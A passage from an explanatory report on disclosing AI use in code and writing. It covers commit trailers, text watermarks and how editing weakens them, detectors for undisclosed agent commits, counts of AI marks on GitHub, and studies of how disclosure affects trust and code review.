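| US copyright registration | The applicant | Yes, above a minimal amount | Yes, above a minimal amount | Only by not registering |
| Northern District of Texas rule | Whoever files the brief | Yes, in briefs | Not unless it is part of a brief | Only by not using generative AI |

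## Can a mark last, and can undisclosed AI use be detected?

A mark can survive copying or heavy editing, but seldom both. Once the mark is gone, software can estimate how likely it is that AI contributed to a work, but it makes too many mistakes to determine whether a particular person used AI.

### Trailers, watermarks and vendors' records

Ines's work could carry a mark in its metadata or wording, or the vendor could keep a record of what the agent wrote.

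| Mark | What goes into the work | What a checker sees | Effect of copying the text | Effect of editing the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trailer or metadata field | A label, sometimes with a digital signature | The label | Usually leaves it behind | None on a trailer, even if it is no longer true |
| Watermark | A bias in the choice of words | A score, if the checker has a detector | None | Weakens it gradually |
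| Vendor's record | Nothing | The vendor's answer | None | Makes a match harder to find |

A commit trailer is plain text that anyone can read or type, so someone could credit Claude with code that a person wrote by hand. The digital signature on a PDF's metadata guards against such forgery, but it stops matching if someone edits the file in a program that doesn't update the signature. Trailers can also disappear in routine work. Amplifying's *State of the Coding Agent Market* (2026) warns that squashing a pull request's commits strips Claude Code's marks.

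A vendor can store what its model produces and search that record for a match when someone asks about a text. Because the record is kept outside the work, nobody can remove it by editing the work. But the vendor has to keep every user's output, including that of people who never publish anything, for as long as anyone might ask. A three-line code fix could match the sessions of many unrelated people, and the vendor has no record of output from a model that someone runs on their own computer. The person checking also has to trust the vendor's answer.

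### How a watermark in the words works

The best-documented text watermark is the "green list" from *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023). A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It gives every token in its vocabulary a score, converts the scores into probabilities and picks one. The watermark changes the scores just before the pick:

1. The program uses the preceding token or tokens to set a random number generator.
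2. The generator divides the vocabulary into a green list and a red list.
3. The program adds a fixed bonus, δ, to the score of every green token.
4. The model picks a token as usual.

The lists change at every step, so the text doesn't keep favouring the same words. Anyone who knows the rule for making the lists can recompute them and count the green tokens without running the model.

The bonus has a large effect only where more than one token is likely. For example, a δ of 2 multiplies a green token's odds against a red one by about 7.4. If two words are equally likely and only one is green, the model then picks the green one 88% of the time. But if the next token has a 99.9% chance of being a colon and the colon is red, the bonus raises the chance of all other tokens combined from 0.1% to only 0.7%.

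The test for the watermark is:

z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

T is the number of tokens in the text, G is the number of green tokens, and γ is the share of the vocabulary on the green list. Unmarked text should contain about γT green tokens. The bottom of the fraction is the standard deviation, the typical amount by which the green count varies by chance, so z is the number of standard deviations by which G exceeds γT. The 2023 paper uses a threshold of 4, which about three in 100,000 unmarked texts would exceed by chance.

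If half the vocabulary is green, a 200-token passage from Ines's report should have about 100 green tokens without a watermark, with a standard deviation of 7.1. With a watermark, if every word choice is free and 80% of the choices are green, G is 160 and z is about 8.5, far above the threshold.

Suppose the rules of the programming language and the surrounding code leave only 50 free choices in 200 tokens of her patch, and 40 of those land on the green list. The other 150 tokens are green about half the time by chance, which adds 75. G is then 115 and z is about 2.1. Roughly one unmarked text in 60 would score that high, so the score doesn't prove that the patch is marked.

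A mark is easier to detect in a longer text, because z grows with the square root of the length. On the same assumptions, the prose would pass the threshold after about 45 tokens and the code after about 710. Two hundred tokens is only about 20 lines of code, so a detector might recognise Ines's full 200-line patch but miss a short bug fix.

Length also protects a watermark against editing. If Ines rewrites half the words in the 200-token passage, G falls to about 130 and z to 4.2, just above the threshold. The real score would be lower, because each green list depends on the tokens before it, so changing one word also spoils the check on the next. In a 2,000-token report with the same amount of rewriting, z would be about 13 before accounting for this effect. *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models* (2023) found that after people had thoroughly paraphrased a marked text,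 the detector could still recognise it from about 800 tokens on average, at a false-alarm rate of one in 100,000.

Mixing marked text with human writing is harder to deal with. If 100 tokens of a 1,000-token document are marked and Ines wrote the rest herself, z for the whole document is only about 1.9. For the marked passage alone, z would be 6, so a detector could test each part separately, but every extra test adds another chance of a false alarm.

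### Watermarks in code

Researchers call the openness of a model's choice its entropy. *WaterMod* (2025) found that average entropy was lower in output for programming exercises and school mathematics than for ordinary web text. Fewer open choices mean fewer green tokens, and *CATMark* (2025) describes the resulting low z-scores and missed detections. A vendor could raise the bonus to compensate, but this is riskier in code than in prose because an unexpected operator can be a bug, while an unexpected synonym rarely does harm.

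One remedy is to leave the forced choices out of the test. *Who Wrote this Code?* (2023) proposed a watermark called SWEET that marks and counts only high-entropy tokens. In the 200 tokens from Ines's patch, the test would cover only the 50 free choices, 40 of them green, and z would double to 4.2. But the checker has to run a model over the code to estimate which choices were free.

Newer designs improve on the green list but still depend on entropy. *WaterSearch* (2025) tested its method on ten tasks, treating short texts and code completion as the two hard cases, and reports much better detection on short texts. *Can we Watermark Low-Entropy LLM Outputs?* (2026) gives a mathematical guarantee that its watermark survives some editing, but only in passages that are long enough and contain a minimum share of uncertain tokens.

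*More Haste, Less Speed* (2026) tested several watermarks, including Google's SynthID, on 250-token passages of web text, with the false alarm rate set at one in 10,000. Moderately weakened versions were the easiest to detect, because these watermarks work in layers and a strong first layer leaves later layers fewer word choices to work with. The margin for detection again shrank as the model's word choices became more predictable.

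The EU's exemption of source code from its marking duty therefore hurts maintainers less than it might seem to, because even a compulsory watermark would go undetected in many of the small patches they receive.

### Commits without a signature

A maintainer who suspects that a contributor removed a trailer usually has only the commit as evidence. Horikawa, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Agent or Human?*, measured how much a commit reveals about whether an agent wrote it. They collected 7,837,946 commits from 1,226 established GitHub projects, covering periods before language-model assistants, after those assistants arrived and after coding agents arrived. They identified the work of five agents (Claude Code, Copilot, Cursor, Devin and Google's Jules) from trailers and account names. After filtering out other bots, they labelled the remaining commits human.

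The researchers then removed the signatures, tool names and links from the text, trained detectors on some projects and tested them on others. The main test used 2.7 million commits from June 2025 to August 2026. The best detector, which used the words in the commit message and changed code, gave a random agent commit a higher score than a random human one 86% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

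The detector was much less useful for picking out individual commits, because agents had made only 5.9% of them. Out of 1,000 commits, it would flag about 88, of which 29 would be agent commits (out of 59) and 59 would be human ones (out of 941), so two out of three flags would be wrong. Some of the "human" commits may be the work of agents whose users had turned the trailer off, and Horikawa and colleagues don't know whether this makes their detectors look better or worse than they are.

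The detectors relied mostly on how much the agents wrote. A typical Claude Code commit message had 73 words, against 10 for a human message in the same projects. A second detector, which used 32 measurements of each commit, such as the length of its message, rated Claude Code's commits as more likely to be an agent's than human ones 79% of the time. When the researchers compared only commits of similar size from the same project, language and month, the figure fell to 54%, barely better than guessing. A developer who writes long, careful messages is therefore more likely to be suspected of using AI. People's messages have also grown longer since language models arrived, which makes the two groups harder to separate.

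The detectors did worse on agents missing from their training data. When the researchers left out Claude Code, the word-based detector ranked Claude Code's commits correctly only 52% of the time. The other detector ranked them correctly 70% of the time, but caught only 0.5% of them at the threshold that had worked for the known agents. A new tool's commits could likewise go almost undetected until someone retrained the detector.

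Accuracy also changed from month to month. A detector trained on data from June 2025, and not retrained, ranked Copilot's commits correctly 83% of the time in July 2025, 61% in May 2026 and 78% in August 2026. Copilot's commit messages often include a line reading "Initial plan", and the drop came when fewer of them did. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol, a general-purpose model given 16 labelled examples, ranked commits correctly 80% of the time, about as well as the specialised detectors on the same sample.

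Ghaleb (2026), in *AgenTag*, is more hopeful, concluding that maintainers can detect undisclosed AI authorship of pull requests without looking at the code. The study used 33,580 pull requests from agents and 6,618 labelled as human. After Ghaleb removed explicit signs of AI, the detector's F1 score, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, was 0.89. It was 0.85 using only the description and 0.65 using only the code.

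The two studies' results are closer than they seem. Ghaleb tested the detector on equal numbers of agent and human pull requests. If it was equally accurate on both, a score of 0.89 would mean it caught 89% of agent work and wrongly flagged 11% of human work. At those rates, in a project where agents wrote 5.9% of the contributions, only about a third of what it flagged would be agent work, almost the same share as for Horikawa and colleagues' best detector.

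Ghaleb also found that 334 (5.0%) of the 6,618 pull requests labelled human-authored contained explicit agent identifiers, such as a trailer naming an AI tool or a link to an agent's session. The dataset's makers had missed these identifiers and counted the pull requests as human only because they came from people's accounts. The 5.0% is a minimum, since an agent's pull request may contain no identifier. The detector, which was not given the identifiers, rated 10.5% of the "human" pull requests as more likely than not to be an agent's work. Ghaleb treats that as an upper bound, but the true share could be higher, because the detector was trained on the same faulty labels and could miss an agent that writes like a person.

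### What a detector's flag is worth

Even a much better detector can't establish whether a particular paper is AI-written. Suppose a journal checks 1,000 papers with a detector that flags 90% of AI-written papers and 2% of the rest. If 5% of the papers are AI-written, it flags 45 of those 50 and 19 of the other 950, so 19 of the 64 flagged papers (30%) are wrongly flagged. If 30% are AI-written, it flags 270 of those 300 and 14 of the other 700, so 14 of the 284 (5%) are wrongly flagged.

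The detector is equally good in both cases, but an editor who doesn't know how common AI use is can't tell whether its flags are wrong about one time in three or one time in 20. An error rate of one in 20 may be good enough for deciding which papers to ask about, but it is poor grounds for rejecting a paper without asking.

Measured false alarm rates vary widely with the kind of writing. The detector that the American Association for Cancer Research used wrongly flagged 0.22% of abstracts from before ChatGPT. At that rate, it would flag about two of the 950 innocent authors. Horikawa and colleagues' best detector wrongly flagged about 6% of human commits, a rate that would flag nearly 60 of the 950. Commit messages are short and follow fewer conventions than abstracts, so a good result on abstracts doesn't carry over to them.

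Early detectors were especially likely to mistake the work of people writing in a second language for AI output. In 2023 Liang and colleagues tested seven detectors on 91 essays that non-native speakers had written for an English exam. On average, the detectors wrongly attributed 61% of these essays to AI, but few of the essays by American schoolchildren.

Those detectors are now out of date, and the cancer association's figures suggest that the problem has shrunk, at least for scientific abstracts. Even if all of its detector's false alarms were on abstracts by non-native speakers, and they wrote only half the abstracts, their false alarm rate would be about 0.4%. Exam essays are a different kind of writing, though, so a school's detector may not do as well.

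Horikawa and colleagues describe a dispute that no detector could have resolved. The maintainer of an open-source media player closed a pull request that changed 95 files and added 8,770 lines, calling it probably AI-generated. Its commits carried no agent's signature, and the contributor said that they had used AI only for autocompletion. More than 240 users endorsed the maintainer's comment, but their support isn't evidence of how the contributor wrote the code. The maintainer didn't need to prove that AI wrote it, because a project can refuse any change that is too big to review.

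Maintainers could still use a detector to decide what to read first, though the benefit is modest. If they read only the 1% of commits that the second detector scored highest, about a third of those would be agents' work, and they would see only 5% of all agent commits. If a project needs to know which commits are agents' work, Horikawa and colleagues advise it to require disclosure and check for it automatically. They also want vendors to record attribution in signed commit metadata that survives squashing.

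### Counting AI use by its marks

Most public figures for AI use on GitHub are counts of marks. The analyst firm RedMonk's *Who's Writing Open Source Code?* covered about 24,000 commits to 15 widely used projects from the first half of 2026. Fewer than 1% listed an AI agent as author or an AI tool as co-author. RedMonk calls this a floor because it leaves out any AI-written code that people submitted as their own.

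*A year of AI disclosure in critical packages* (2026), a blog post from August, extended the count to 5,682 repositories behind the software packages that other programs depend on most. The share of commits with an explicit AI marker rose from 0.48% in August 2025 to 5.32% in July 2026.

AI use did not necessarily rise tenfold too. The share of commits with an agent as author hardly changed, from 0.40% to 0.41%. Nearly all the growth came from commits in which a person disclosed AI help or left in an automatic trailer disclosing it. Claude Code trailers rose from 97 in December to 2,037 in March, while Copilot's rose from one to two. According to the post, Anthropic released two new models in February. A developer who switched to Claude Code that month from an assistant that leaves no mark would have raised the count without using AI more, because Claude Code adds a trailer by default.

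Changes in the tools can have the same effect. According to Amplifying, the code editor Cursor signed almost no commits before February 2026, but about a million a month that spring, after its makers introduced a new attribution system. Anyone who measured use by signatures would have concluded that Cursor went from almost no users to a great many within weeks.

The measured rate depends even more on which projects are counted than on which marks are. Using RedMonk's two signals, the August post found AI markers in 0.54% of commits in RedMonk's 15 projects for the first half of 2026, and in 3.57% of commits in its own, much larger set. Adding two more kinds of signal raised each figure by only about half a percentage point. Ten repositories supplied 40.8% of marked commits over the year, and four out of five active repositories had none. Among packages for Microsoft's .NET platform, the rate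 was 6.84%, but it fell to 0.88% when the repositories of Microsoft and closely related organisations were excluded.

Anyone counting AI marks also has to know what to look for. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) notes that agents don't always capitalise their trailers in the same way, and that some also add a line such as "Generated by: Claude". *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026), a census of 180 million repositories, needed one method for agents with their own accounts, another for messages containing "Generated by Replit" and a third for Aider, which adds its name to the developer's. A search that is too broad also picks up credits to people, and the August post had to discard Assisted-by trailers that thanked human colleagues.

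Some tools barely appear in these counts. Google's command-line agent, Gemini CLI, doesn't sign its work by default. Amplifying treats OpenAI's Codex as a tool that doesn't sign commits either, although OpenAI had given it a default trailer by March. Few of those trailers seem to appear in the most important packages, since Codex accounted for only 236 of the 17,392 tool names in the August count.

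GitHub can see more than outside researchers because it has internal data. Using that data, Rojas (2026), in *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests*, reports that more than 40% of pull requests in September 2026 began with a draft from a detectable agent, up from 17% in March. GitHub also calls its figure a floor. Amplifying relied on public signals and found agents in 17.8% of 1,990 recent public pull requests in late November. Both figures could be right, because GitHub's records may reveal agents that left no public mark. Neither contradicts the August post's 5.32%, which is a share of commits in heavily used packages.

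The true share of AI work also determines how far a maintainer can trust a detector. If agents wrote 40% of a project's commits, about five in six of the flags from Horikawa and colleagues' best detector would be correct, compared with one in three in their test. But the maintainer would have to know that share, and contributors can remove the marks that would reveal it.

### Recording which lines AI wrote

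A trailer covers a whole commit, so it can't show which of Ines's 200 lines came from the agent. She would need that information to register a copyright, and a maintainer would need it to replace the agent's code after a licensing dispute.

Developers can store more detailed records in Git notes, which attach information to a commit without changing its message or identifier. But Git doesn't normally include notes when someone copies a repository, so the record can easily stay behind on the computer where the agent ran. The August count didn't include AI records kept in notes, so it would have missed any commit that declared AI help only there.

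A line-by-line record also needs constant upkeep. Horikawa and colleagues cite a study in which 45.1% of merged Claude Code pull requests had undergone further changes, including bug fixes. If Ines renames a variable in one of the agent's lines, the line is probably still the agent's work, but if she rewrites everything except the variable, it is probably hers. A program comparing the two versions would need a rule for the cases in between. Few projects ask for this much detail, and Hora and colleagues found only one such request in their survey of AI policies.

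## What happens to people who disclose, and to those who read the disclosure?

People who disclose AI use often lose some of their audience's trust, but software engineers who use AI themselves don't seem to hold it against a colleague. Readers rate a text as less accurate when it has an AI label, though it persuades them almost as much. Reviewers spend longer on code with an AI label, but nobody seems to have measured whether they find more faults in it.

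### Trust in people who disclose

*The transparency dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) reports 13 experiments in which participants consistently trusted people who disclosed AI use less than people who didn't. More than 5,000 people took part, according to the researchers' own summary, *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less* (University of Arizona, 2025). The tasks included writing messages, analysing data and making art, and the AI users included supervisors, professors, designers and investment funds.

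The University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* reports that trust fell by 16% among students whose professor had used AI for grading, by 18% among investors judging a firm that used it in advertisements, and by 20% among a graphic designer's clients. According to Glessmer (2025), the grading experiment also included a professor who had help from a teaching assistant, which makes it easier to separate a reaction to AI from a reaction to any kind of help.

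The trust penalty appeared whether disclosure was voluntary or compulsory, so an author can't avoid it by pointing out that the journal required a statement. *Where AI Use Is Normalized* (Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues, 2026) reports that it also persisted when people said they had used AI only for proofreading. A journal that made authors declare even copy-editing could therefore lead readers to trust them somewhat less because of very minor help.

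Trust fell further when a third party exposed someone's AI use than when the person disclosed it, and the researchers suggest that being upfront may be the better policy. But this depends on how likely exposure is. Suppose Ines would lose twice as much trust if she were exposed as she would by disclosing. She would then lose less trust on average by staying silent if her chance of being caught were below 50%. Since nobody can reliably prove that AI wrote a particular patch, her chance is probably much lower than that, and a purely self-interested contributor would often stay silent.

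In *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?*, a 2026 follow-up, Schilke and Reimann studied why disclosure lowers trust by analysing people's written reactions to AI use and then running an experiment with a fictional scenario. Disclosure made a person's way of working seem less typical. That made the person seem less committed to the job and then less authentic, which lowered trust. If this is right, the loss of trust should shrink as AI use becomes typical. It might not disappear, because someone can consider AI use normal and still think that a colleague who relies on it isn't trying very hard.

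### Identical code, lower ratings for its author

Gai, Hou and Tu tested for a similar penalty among programmers in *Competence Penalty Is a Barrier to the Adoption of New Technology* (2025). Each of 1,026 engineers at a large Chinese technology company reviewed the same Python code. The researchers told some engineers that the author had used AI and others that the author hadn't, and varied whether the author was a man or a woman.

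In *Fear of judgment deters women from AI tools*, Çıtak (2025) reports that reviewers rated the code's author as less competent when AI was used. On an 11-point scale, the average competence rating was 6.80 without AI and 6.18 with it, a drop of 9%, or 0.31 standard deviations (d = −0.31). Ratings of the code itself averaged 7.02 in one group and 6.90 in the other, a difference small enough to be chance.

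Part of that penalty may be a reasonable inference rather than prejudice. If an AI wrote much of the code, good code is weaker evidence that the author is a good programmer. Reviewers of AI-assisted code thought the author had contributed 40% of it on average when the author was a man, and 35% when the author was a woman. But this reasoning can't justify assuming that a woman contributed less to identical code, or explain why the penalty depended so heavily on who was reviewing.

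| Who gave the rating | Whose competence | Drop when the author had used AI |
|---|---|---|
| All reviewers | Men | 0.41 points |
| All reviewers | Women | 0.83 points |
| Reviewers who hadn't adopted AI | All authors | 0.90 points |
| Reviewers who had adopted AI | All authors | No significant change |
| Men who hadn't adopted AI | Women | 1.79 points |

Butler and colleagues report that the penalty had an effect size of −0.46 among reviewers who hadn't adopted AI and −0.02 among those who had. The evidence that women face a larger penalty overall is weaker than the table suggests, because Çıtak's figures imply that the gap between women's drop and men's could be anywhere from about zero to 0.9 points, so it might be chance. The 1.79-point drop is much harder to dismiss, although it comes from only one group of reviewers.

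In *Research* (2025), a working paper from the same team, Acar, Gai and colleagues say the penalty was also more severe for older workers. But the experiment Çıtak describes varied only the author's gender and AI use. In Çıtak's account, the evidence on age comes from a separate survey, in which older engineers expected a slightly larger penalty than younger ones did.

That survey asked 919 engineers whether their manager would think less of their coding ability on learning that they used AI. Of those who expected a large penalty, 33% had adopted AI, compared with 61% of those who expected almost none. This doesn't prove that fear of the penalty kept people from using AI, because someone who distrusts AI may assume that their manager does too. Most engineers weren't very worried, with average agreement below 2 on a seven-point scale for both men and women. Yet only 41% of the company's engineers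 had used its AI assistant even once during 2024, so most of those who didn't use it must have had other reasons.

### No detected penalty at Microsoft

Butler and colleagues ran a similar experiment at Microsoft in October and November 2025 and found no penalty for AI use. Each of 447 software engineers reviewed the same four pieces of code. The researchers attributed the code to four fictional engineers with gender-neutral photos, two junior (Level 1) and two senior (Principal). At each grade, one engineer's commit message ended with "AI was used to assist with code generation," and the other's ended with a statement that the engineer had used no AI. The researchers shuffled the combinations so that any piece of code could appear under any engineer's name and with either statement.

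Disclosing AI use changed the author's competence rating by d = −0.07, which could easily be chance. The margin of error rules out a penalty even half as large as the one Gai and colleagues found. Disclosure also had no detectable effect on ratings of the code, judgements of the author's laziness, hiring recommendations or the number of review comments.

Reviewers rated identical code as lower in quality, less readable and less secure when it was labelled as a junior engineer's work, and they thought its author less skilful. Senior reviewers were no harsher on junior authors than junior reviewers were. The experiment gives no sign that disclosing AI use lowered junior authors' ratings further.

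Reviewers may have noticed the author's grade more than the AI statement, though. The name, photo and job title stayed at the top of the page, while the AI statement was an ordinary sentence in the commit message. Butler and colleagues didn't check whether each participant had noticed that sentence. When reviewers added written feedback, they mentioned AI in 28 of 238 reviews of AI-labelled code and in 7 of 236 reviews of the rest. Some clearly noticed the label, but if many missed it, the experiment would underestimate any penalty.

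The comparison also differs from the choice most contributors face. Ines would normally choose between disclosing AI use and saying nothing, and few programmers write that they used no AI. Where nearly everyone uses AI, saying so could look odd or even count against the author, and the comparison would then hide a penalty for disclosure.

The result comes from one company, which sells an AI coding assistant and employs several of the researchers. It's also a year old and concerns AI that assisted a human author. Reviewers might react differently to a patch like Ines's, most of which an agent wrote, or to an automatic co-author trailer.

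### Why the experiments disagree

The simplest explanation is that the reviewers at Microsoft were used to AI. Of the 447 participants, 97.8% used it to write code at least occasionally. If the few who never did had penalised authors as heavily as the non-adopters in Gai's study, and everyone else as lightly as the adopters in that study, the average effect would have been about −0.03. That is close to what Butler and colleagues found, so the two studies may not conflict.

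Making staff use AI may not remove the penalty, because Gai's adopters chose the tool and may have thought better of AI users to begin with. An engineer whose employer requires an AI assistant could use it every day and still look down on colleagues who rely on it.

An experiment by Atlassian, a workplace software company, is evidence that wide use of AI doesn't remove the penalty for disclosing it. *New research shows honesty about AI use at work is backfiring* reports that 94% of US knowledge workers said they used AI at work. In a test with nearly 1,000 of them, participants were 24 percentage points less likely to recommend a fictional colleague for a prominent project if the colleague had disclosed AI use, even though the work was identical. They also rated the colleague as "10x lazier", a ratio that is hard to interpret without knowing the scale.

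The difference may depend partly on what people are judging. Engineers reviewing code can examine the work itself, so they have less need to guess the author's effort from how it was produced. An investor deciding whether to trust a fund has much less evidence. But Gai's reviewers could also see the code and still marked its author down, so this can't be the whole explanation.

Results also depend on how an experiment asks for a judgement. In *Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches*, Iannone, Camporese and colleagues (2026) had 111 master's students and 14 professionals choose between two patches for each of four security flaws. After each choice, the researchers said that a person had written one patch and an AI the other, although AI models had written both, and let participants change their minds. Most ignored the information, but those who switched tended to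 choose the patch they thought a person had written, and some openly admitted the bias.

A forced choice can reveal a slight preference that ratings would miss. A reviewer who would give two patches the same score may still choose between them based on who supposedly wrote each one. A maintainer who gets two fixes for the same bug faces such a choice, but one who only has to decide whether Ines's patch works does not.

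How much disclosure is likely to hurt Ines therefore depends on who reviews her work. Maintainers who use coding agents every day probably won't think less of her, but a client who hired her for her own expertise or a manager who has never used an agent might.

### What labels do to readers

If Ines publishes her crash report with an AI label, readers will probably consider it less accurate than the same report without one. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) tested labels on texts about a policy and found that they lowered perceived accuracy and interest in the policy. The labels did not significantly affect support for the policy, and it made no significant difference whether the text argued for one side or covered both.

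*Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) likewise found that messages changed people's views by nearly the same amount whether the label named an expert AI model, a human policy expert or nobody. So readers can be sceptical of a text and still be persuaded by it. This is awkward for the EU's labelling duty, which is partly meant to protect people from manipulation, because knowing that AI wrote an article may not make readers any better at resisting its argument.

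Readers who see a label may also overestimate AI's part in the text. A 2024 experiment by Altay and Gilardi, described in *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025), found that labels reduced trust even in true headlines, because participants assumed AI had written the whole text. If Ines wrote her report herself and used a chatbot only to shorten the introduction, a bare "AI" label could mislead readers about the rest.

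A longer statement could correct that impression, but it can also lower readers' trust. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026) compared disclosures with different levels of detail on news articles and found that some lowered trust and others didn't. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) describes research on detailed disclosures that covered how the newsroom had used AI, who had overseen it and who was accountable. Readers said they preferred the detail and checked sources more often, but they reported less trust and were less willing to subscribe.

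Lower trust can be good for readers. If an article contains errors, a reader who checks its sources is better off than one who believes it. But the publisher still loses subscribers, so it has a commercial reason to disclose as briefly as the law allows. In the EU, it can avoid the label by having an editor review the article and take responsibility for it.

### Whether people take unlabelled work to be human

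Labelling some items as AI-made can make people more willing to believe unlabelled ones. Research summarised in *Unspectacular Feed* found that after participants had seen AI labels on images, they became more receptive to false claims shown with human-made pictures and more sceptical of true claims shown with labelled AI pictures. Participants seem to have treated the label as a guide to whether a claim was true, when it only showed where the picture came from.

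*EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) describes a similar effect with warnings on disputed content. When only some items carried a warning, people found the rest more credible, even after researchers explained how the labelling worked. Those warnings were about accuracy, so the effect may be weaker for labels that mention only AI.

Doubt can also spread to texts that people wrote. In a 2019 experiment by Jakesch and colleagues, participants read human-written profiles of Airbnb hosts. Attributing a profile to AI lowered trust in the host only when participants believed that some of the profiles were written by AI and others by people. Readers may therefore judge texts on their content until they learn that some are AI-written, and then start trying to work out which ones.

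These experiments measured belief in a text's content or trust in its author. None tested directly whether readers assume that a person wrote an unlabelled text. If readers do assume this, they will often be wrong. A label may also be missing because an editor checked the text or because someone ignored a disclosure rule.

People who hide their AI use benefit from this uncertainty. *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts* (2026) showed readers AI-altered posts without telling them about the AI, and found no general loss of trust compared with human-written posts. In Schilke and Reimann's experiments, readers lost trust because they learned about the AI. If two people published equally good AI-assisted posts, only the one who disclosed the AI's help would lose trust.

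### Whether reviewers find more faults

Reviewers say they treat AI-written code more cautiously. In *Plausible Is Not Enough*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) asked 239 practitioners in 31 countries matching questions about human-authored and AI-authored pull requests. Of the respondents, 64.9% said they initially trusted AI-authored pull requests less, and 61.1% said they needed more evidence before approving one. If they still had doubts at the end of a review, 43.9% said they would block an AI-authored change, compared with 19.4% for a human-authored one.

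They also wanted to know who would answer for the code. If ownership were unclear, 29.3% would pause their review of an AI-authored pull request, twice the share who would do so for a human-authored one. A bare disclosure doesn't resolve this, so Ines would help such a reviewer more by explaining how she tested the patch and confirming that she would fix any problems.

*Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026), a second October 2026 paper on 239 practitioners in 31 countries, examined how reviewers decide whether a pull request deserves their time. Reviewers said they didn't automatically reject a contribution because AI wrote it. They were more willing to review one if it had a limited scope and a clear reason for the change, and if the contributor answered questions. The study relied on these self-reports and didn't measure how long reviews took or how many faults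 reviewers found.

Eye-tracking suggests that what reviewers do can differ from what they say. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) had 32 practitioners review four Python files adapted from human-written code that predated ChatGPT. Some passages were labelled as the work of a fictional AI tool, while other participants saw the same passages without the label. Reviewers looked at labelled code for longer, by about 5 seconds (33%) on a six-line passage and about 15 seconds (60%) on a more complex 25-line one.

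However, they didn't read it more closely. Khojah and colleagues measured how far participants' eyes jumped between pauses, since shorter jumps suggest more careful reading. The label made no difference to the length of the jumps, although many participants said they had been more thorough with AI code. The researchers had planted faults in the files but deliberately didn't score who found them, so it's unclear whether the extra time was useful.

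Suspicion may not explain all of the extra time, because the label included the prompt that had supposedly produced the code. Of the 32 participants, 14 used the prompt as documentation or as a specification to check the code against. This supports the Software Freedom Conservancy's view that prompts are worth keeping, since a reviewer can do more with the prompt than with only the knowledge that AI was involved.

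Two other experiments come closer to measuring faults. Singh and colleagues (2026) had 385 developers decide whether to accept code changes, some of them incorrect, each labelled as written by a person or by an AI. According to Rahman and colleagues' summary in *Plausible Is Not Enough*, the evidence did not show that the label affected these decisions, but developers accepted more incorrect changes when the code was complex. If that holds for real projects, asking Ines to split her patch into smaller, simpler changes might prevent more bugs than asking her to disclose the agent's part.

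Tang and colleagues (2024) found more encouraging results among 28 students who had to check and repair AI-generated code. According to *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), participants couldn't reliably recognise such code unaided, but those who knew where it came from searched and verified more, and their repairs were better on some measures. However, someone repairing code already expects a fault, while a reviewer has to notice it first.

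Records from real projects can't show whether disclosure itself changes how reviewers treat code. Human reviewers go through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-generated code, according to a study of 278,790 review conversations cited in *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, and Kraishan found slightly more questions on commits that credited AI. Both differences could come from the code rather than the disclosure. To test this properly, researchers would give reviewers pull requests with known faults, tell half the reviewers about the AI's part, and record the faults each group found, the false alarms it raised and the time it took.

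The answer matters because reviewing time is scarce. If the largest increase that Khojah and colleagues measured applied to a whole patch, a 20-minute review would take 32 minutes. The extra time would be worthwhile if the reviewer caught a serious bug, but wasted if they only looked at the same lines for longer.

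## Should disclosure be compulsory or left to the user?

The case for making Ines disclose her agent's part is strong when other people have to act on the work and would act differently if they knew, but weak when the work is only for her own use or the agent merely tidied her sentences. Researchers and programmers disagree about how much help should count in the cases in between, and some have changed their minds.

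### The case for compulsion

Hora and colleagues describe reviewers' attention as scarce and often unpaid, and say that contributors traditionally put in effort of their own in return. An agent upsets this exchange, but if Ines has to disclose its part, the reviewer can at least decide how much time to give her patch. In the forum discussion *AI attributions in commits?*, a developer of the wiki software XWiki said that simply knowing about AI's part could lead reviewers to check some changes more closely.

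*AI-generated contributions to Qt* (Zahorodnii, 2026) quotes a developer of Qt, a toolkit for building applications, who replied to a similar proposal that a disclaimer would just give contributors an excuse for not understanding their code. Disclosure also does little to help reviewers pick out patches for closer reading once most contributors use AI. If 90 of 100 patches carry a disclaimer, a reviewer who reads those more closely saves time on only ten.

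A project may also need to find AI-written code years later. The Apache Software Foundation's *Commit messages for AI-assisted code*, an unofficial draft, treats commit messages as the main record of where code came from. *How and why I attribute LLM-derived code* (2026), a developer's blog post, recommends marking each commit separately, so that any doubt about AI code affects only the smallest unit of work. If a court ruled against everything one model had produced, the project might have to replace a few commits instead of a whole feature.

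Most copyright complaints would probably concern particular code rather than a whole model. Someone who accuses a project of copying their code would normally identify the passage, and the maintainers could search for it whether or not anyone had marked it as AI-generated. Marks would help with a ruling on a whole model, but only if they named the model and nearly everyone used them. The Linux kernel's tag met neither condition by the time its developers dropped it.

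Readers of published work have a different complaint. They may be relying on a model's judgement when they think it is a person's. Fairless (2026), in *Reasoning transparency demands AI-use disclosure*, wants organisations to disclose AI use when they communicate with the public, and individuals to disclose it even in conversation. Johnson (2026), in *Provenance, Not Prohibition*, argues that readers of academic work must be able to trace how its authors produced and verified their claims.

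A sentence such as "ChatGPT helped with this article" doesn't show whether the author checked every figure or none. Leiden Madtrics' *Why AI transparency is not enough* objects that the supporters of one standard disclosure scheme don't explain what editors and reviewers should do with the information, and that they equate disclosure with taking responsibility. Johnson's proposal partly meets this objection because it pairs disclosure with explicit verification.

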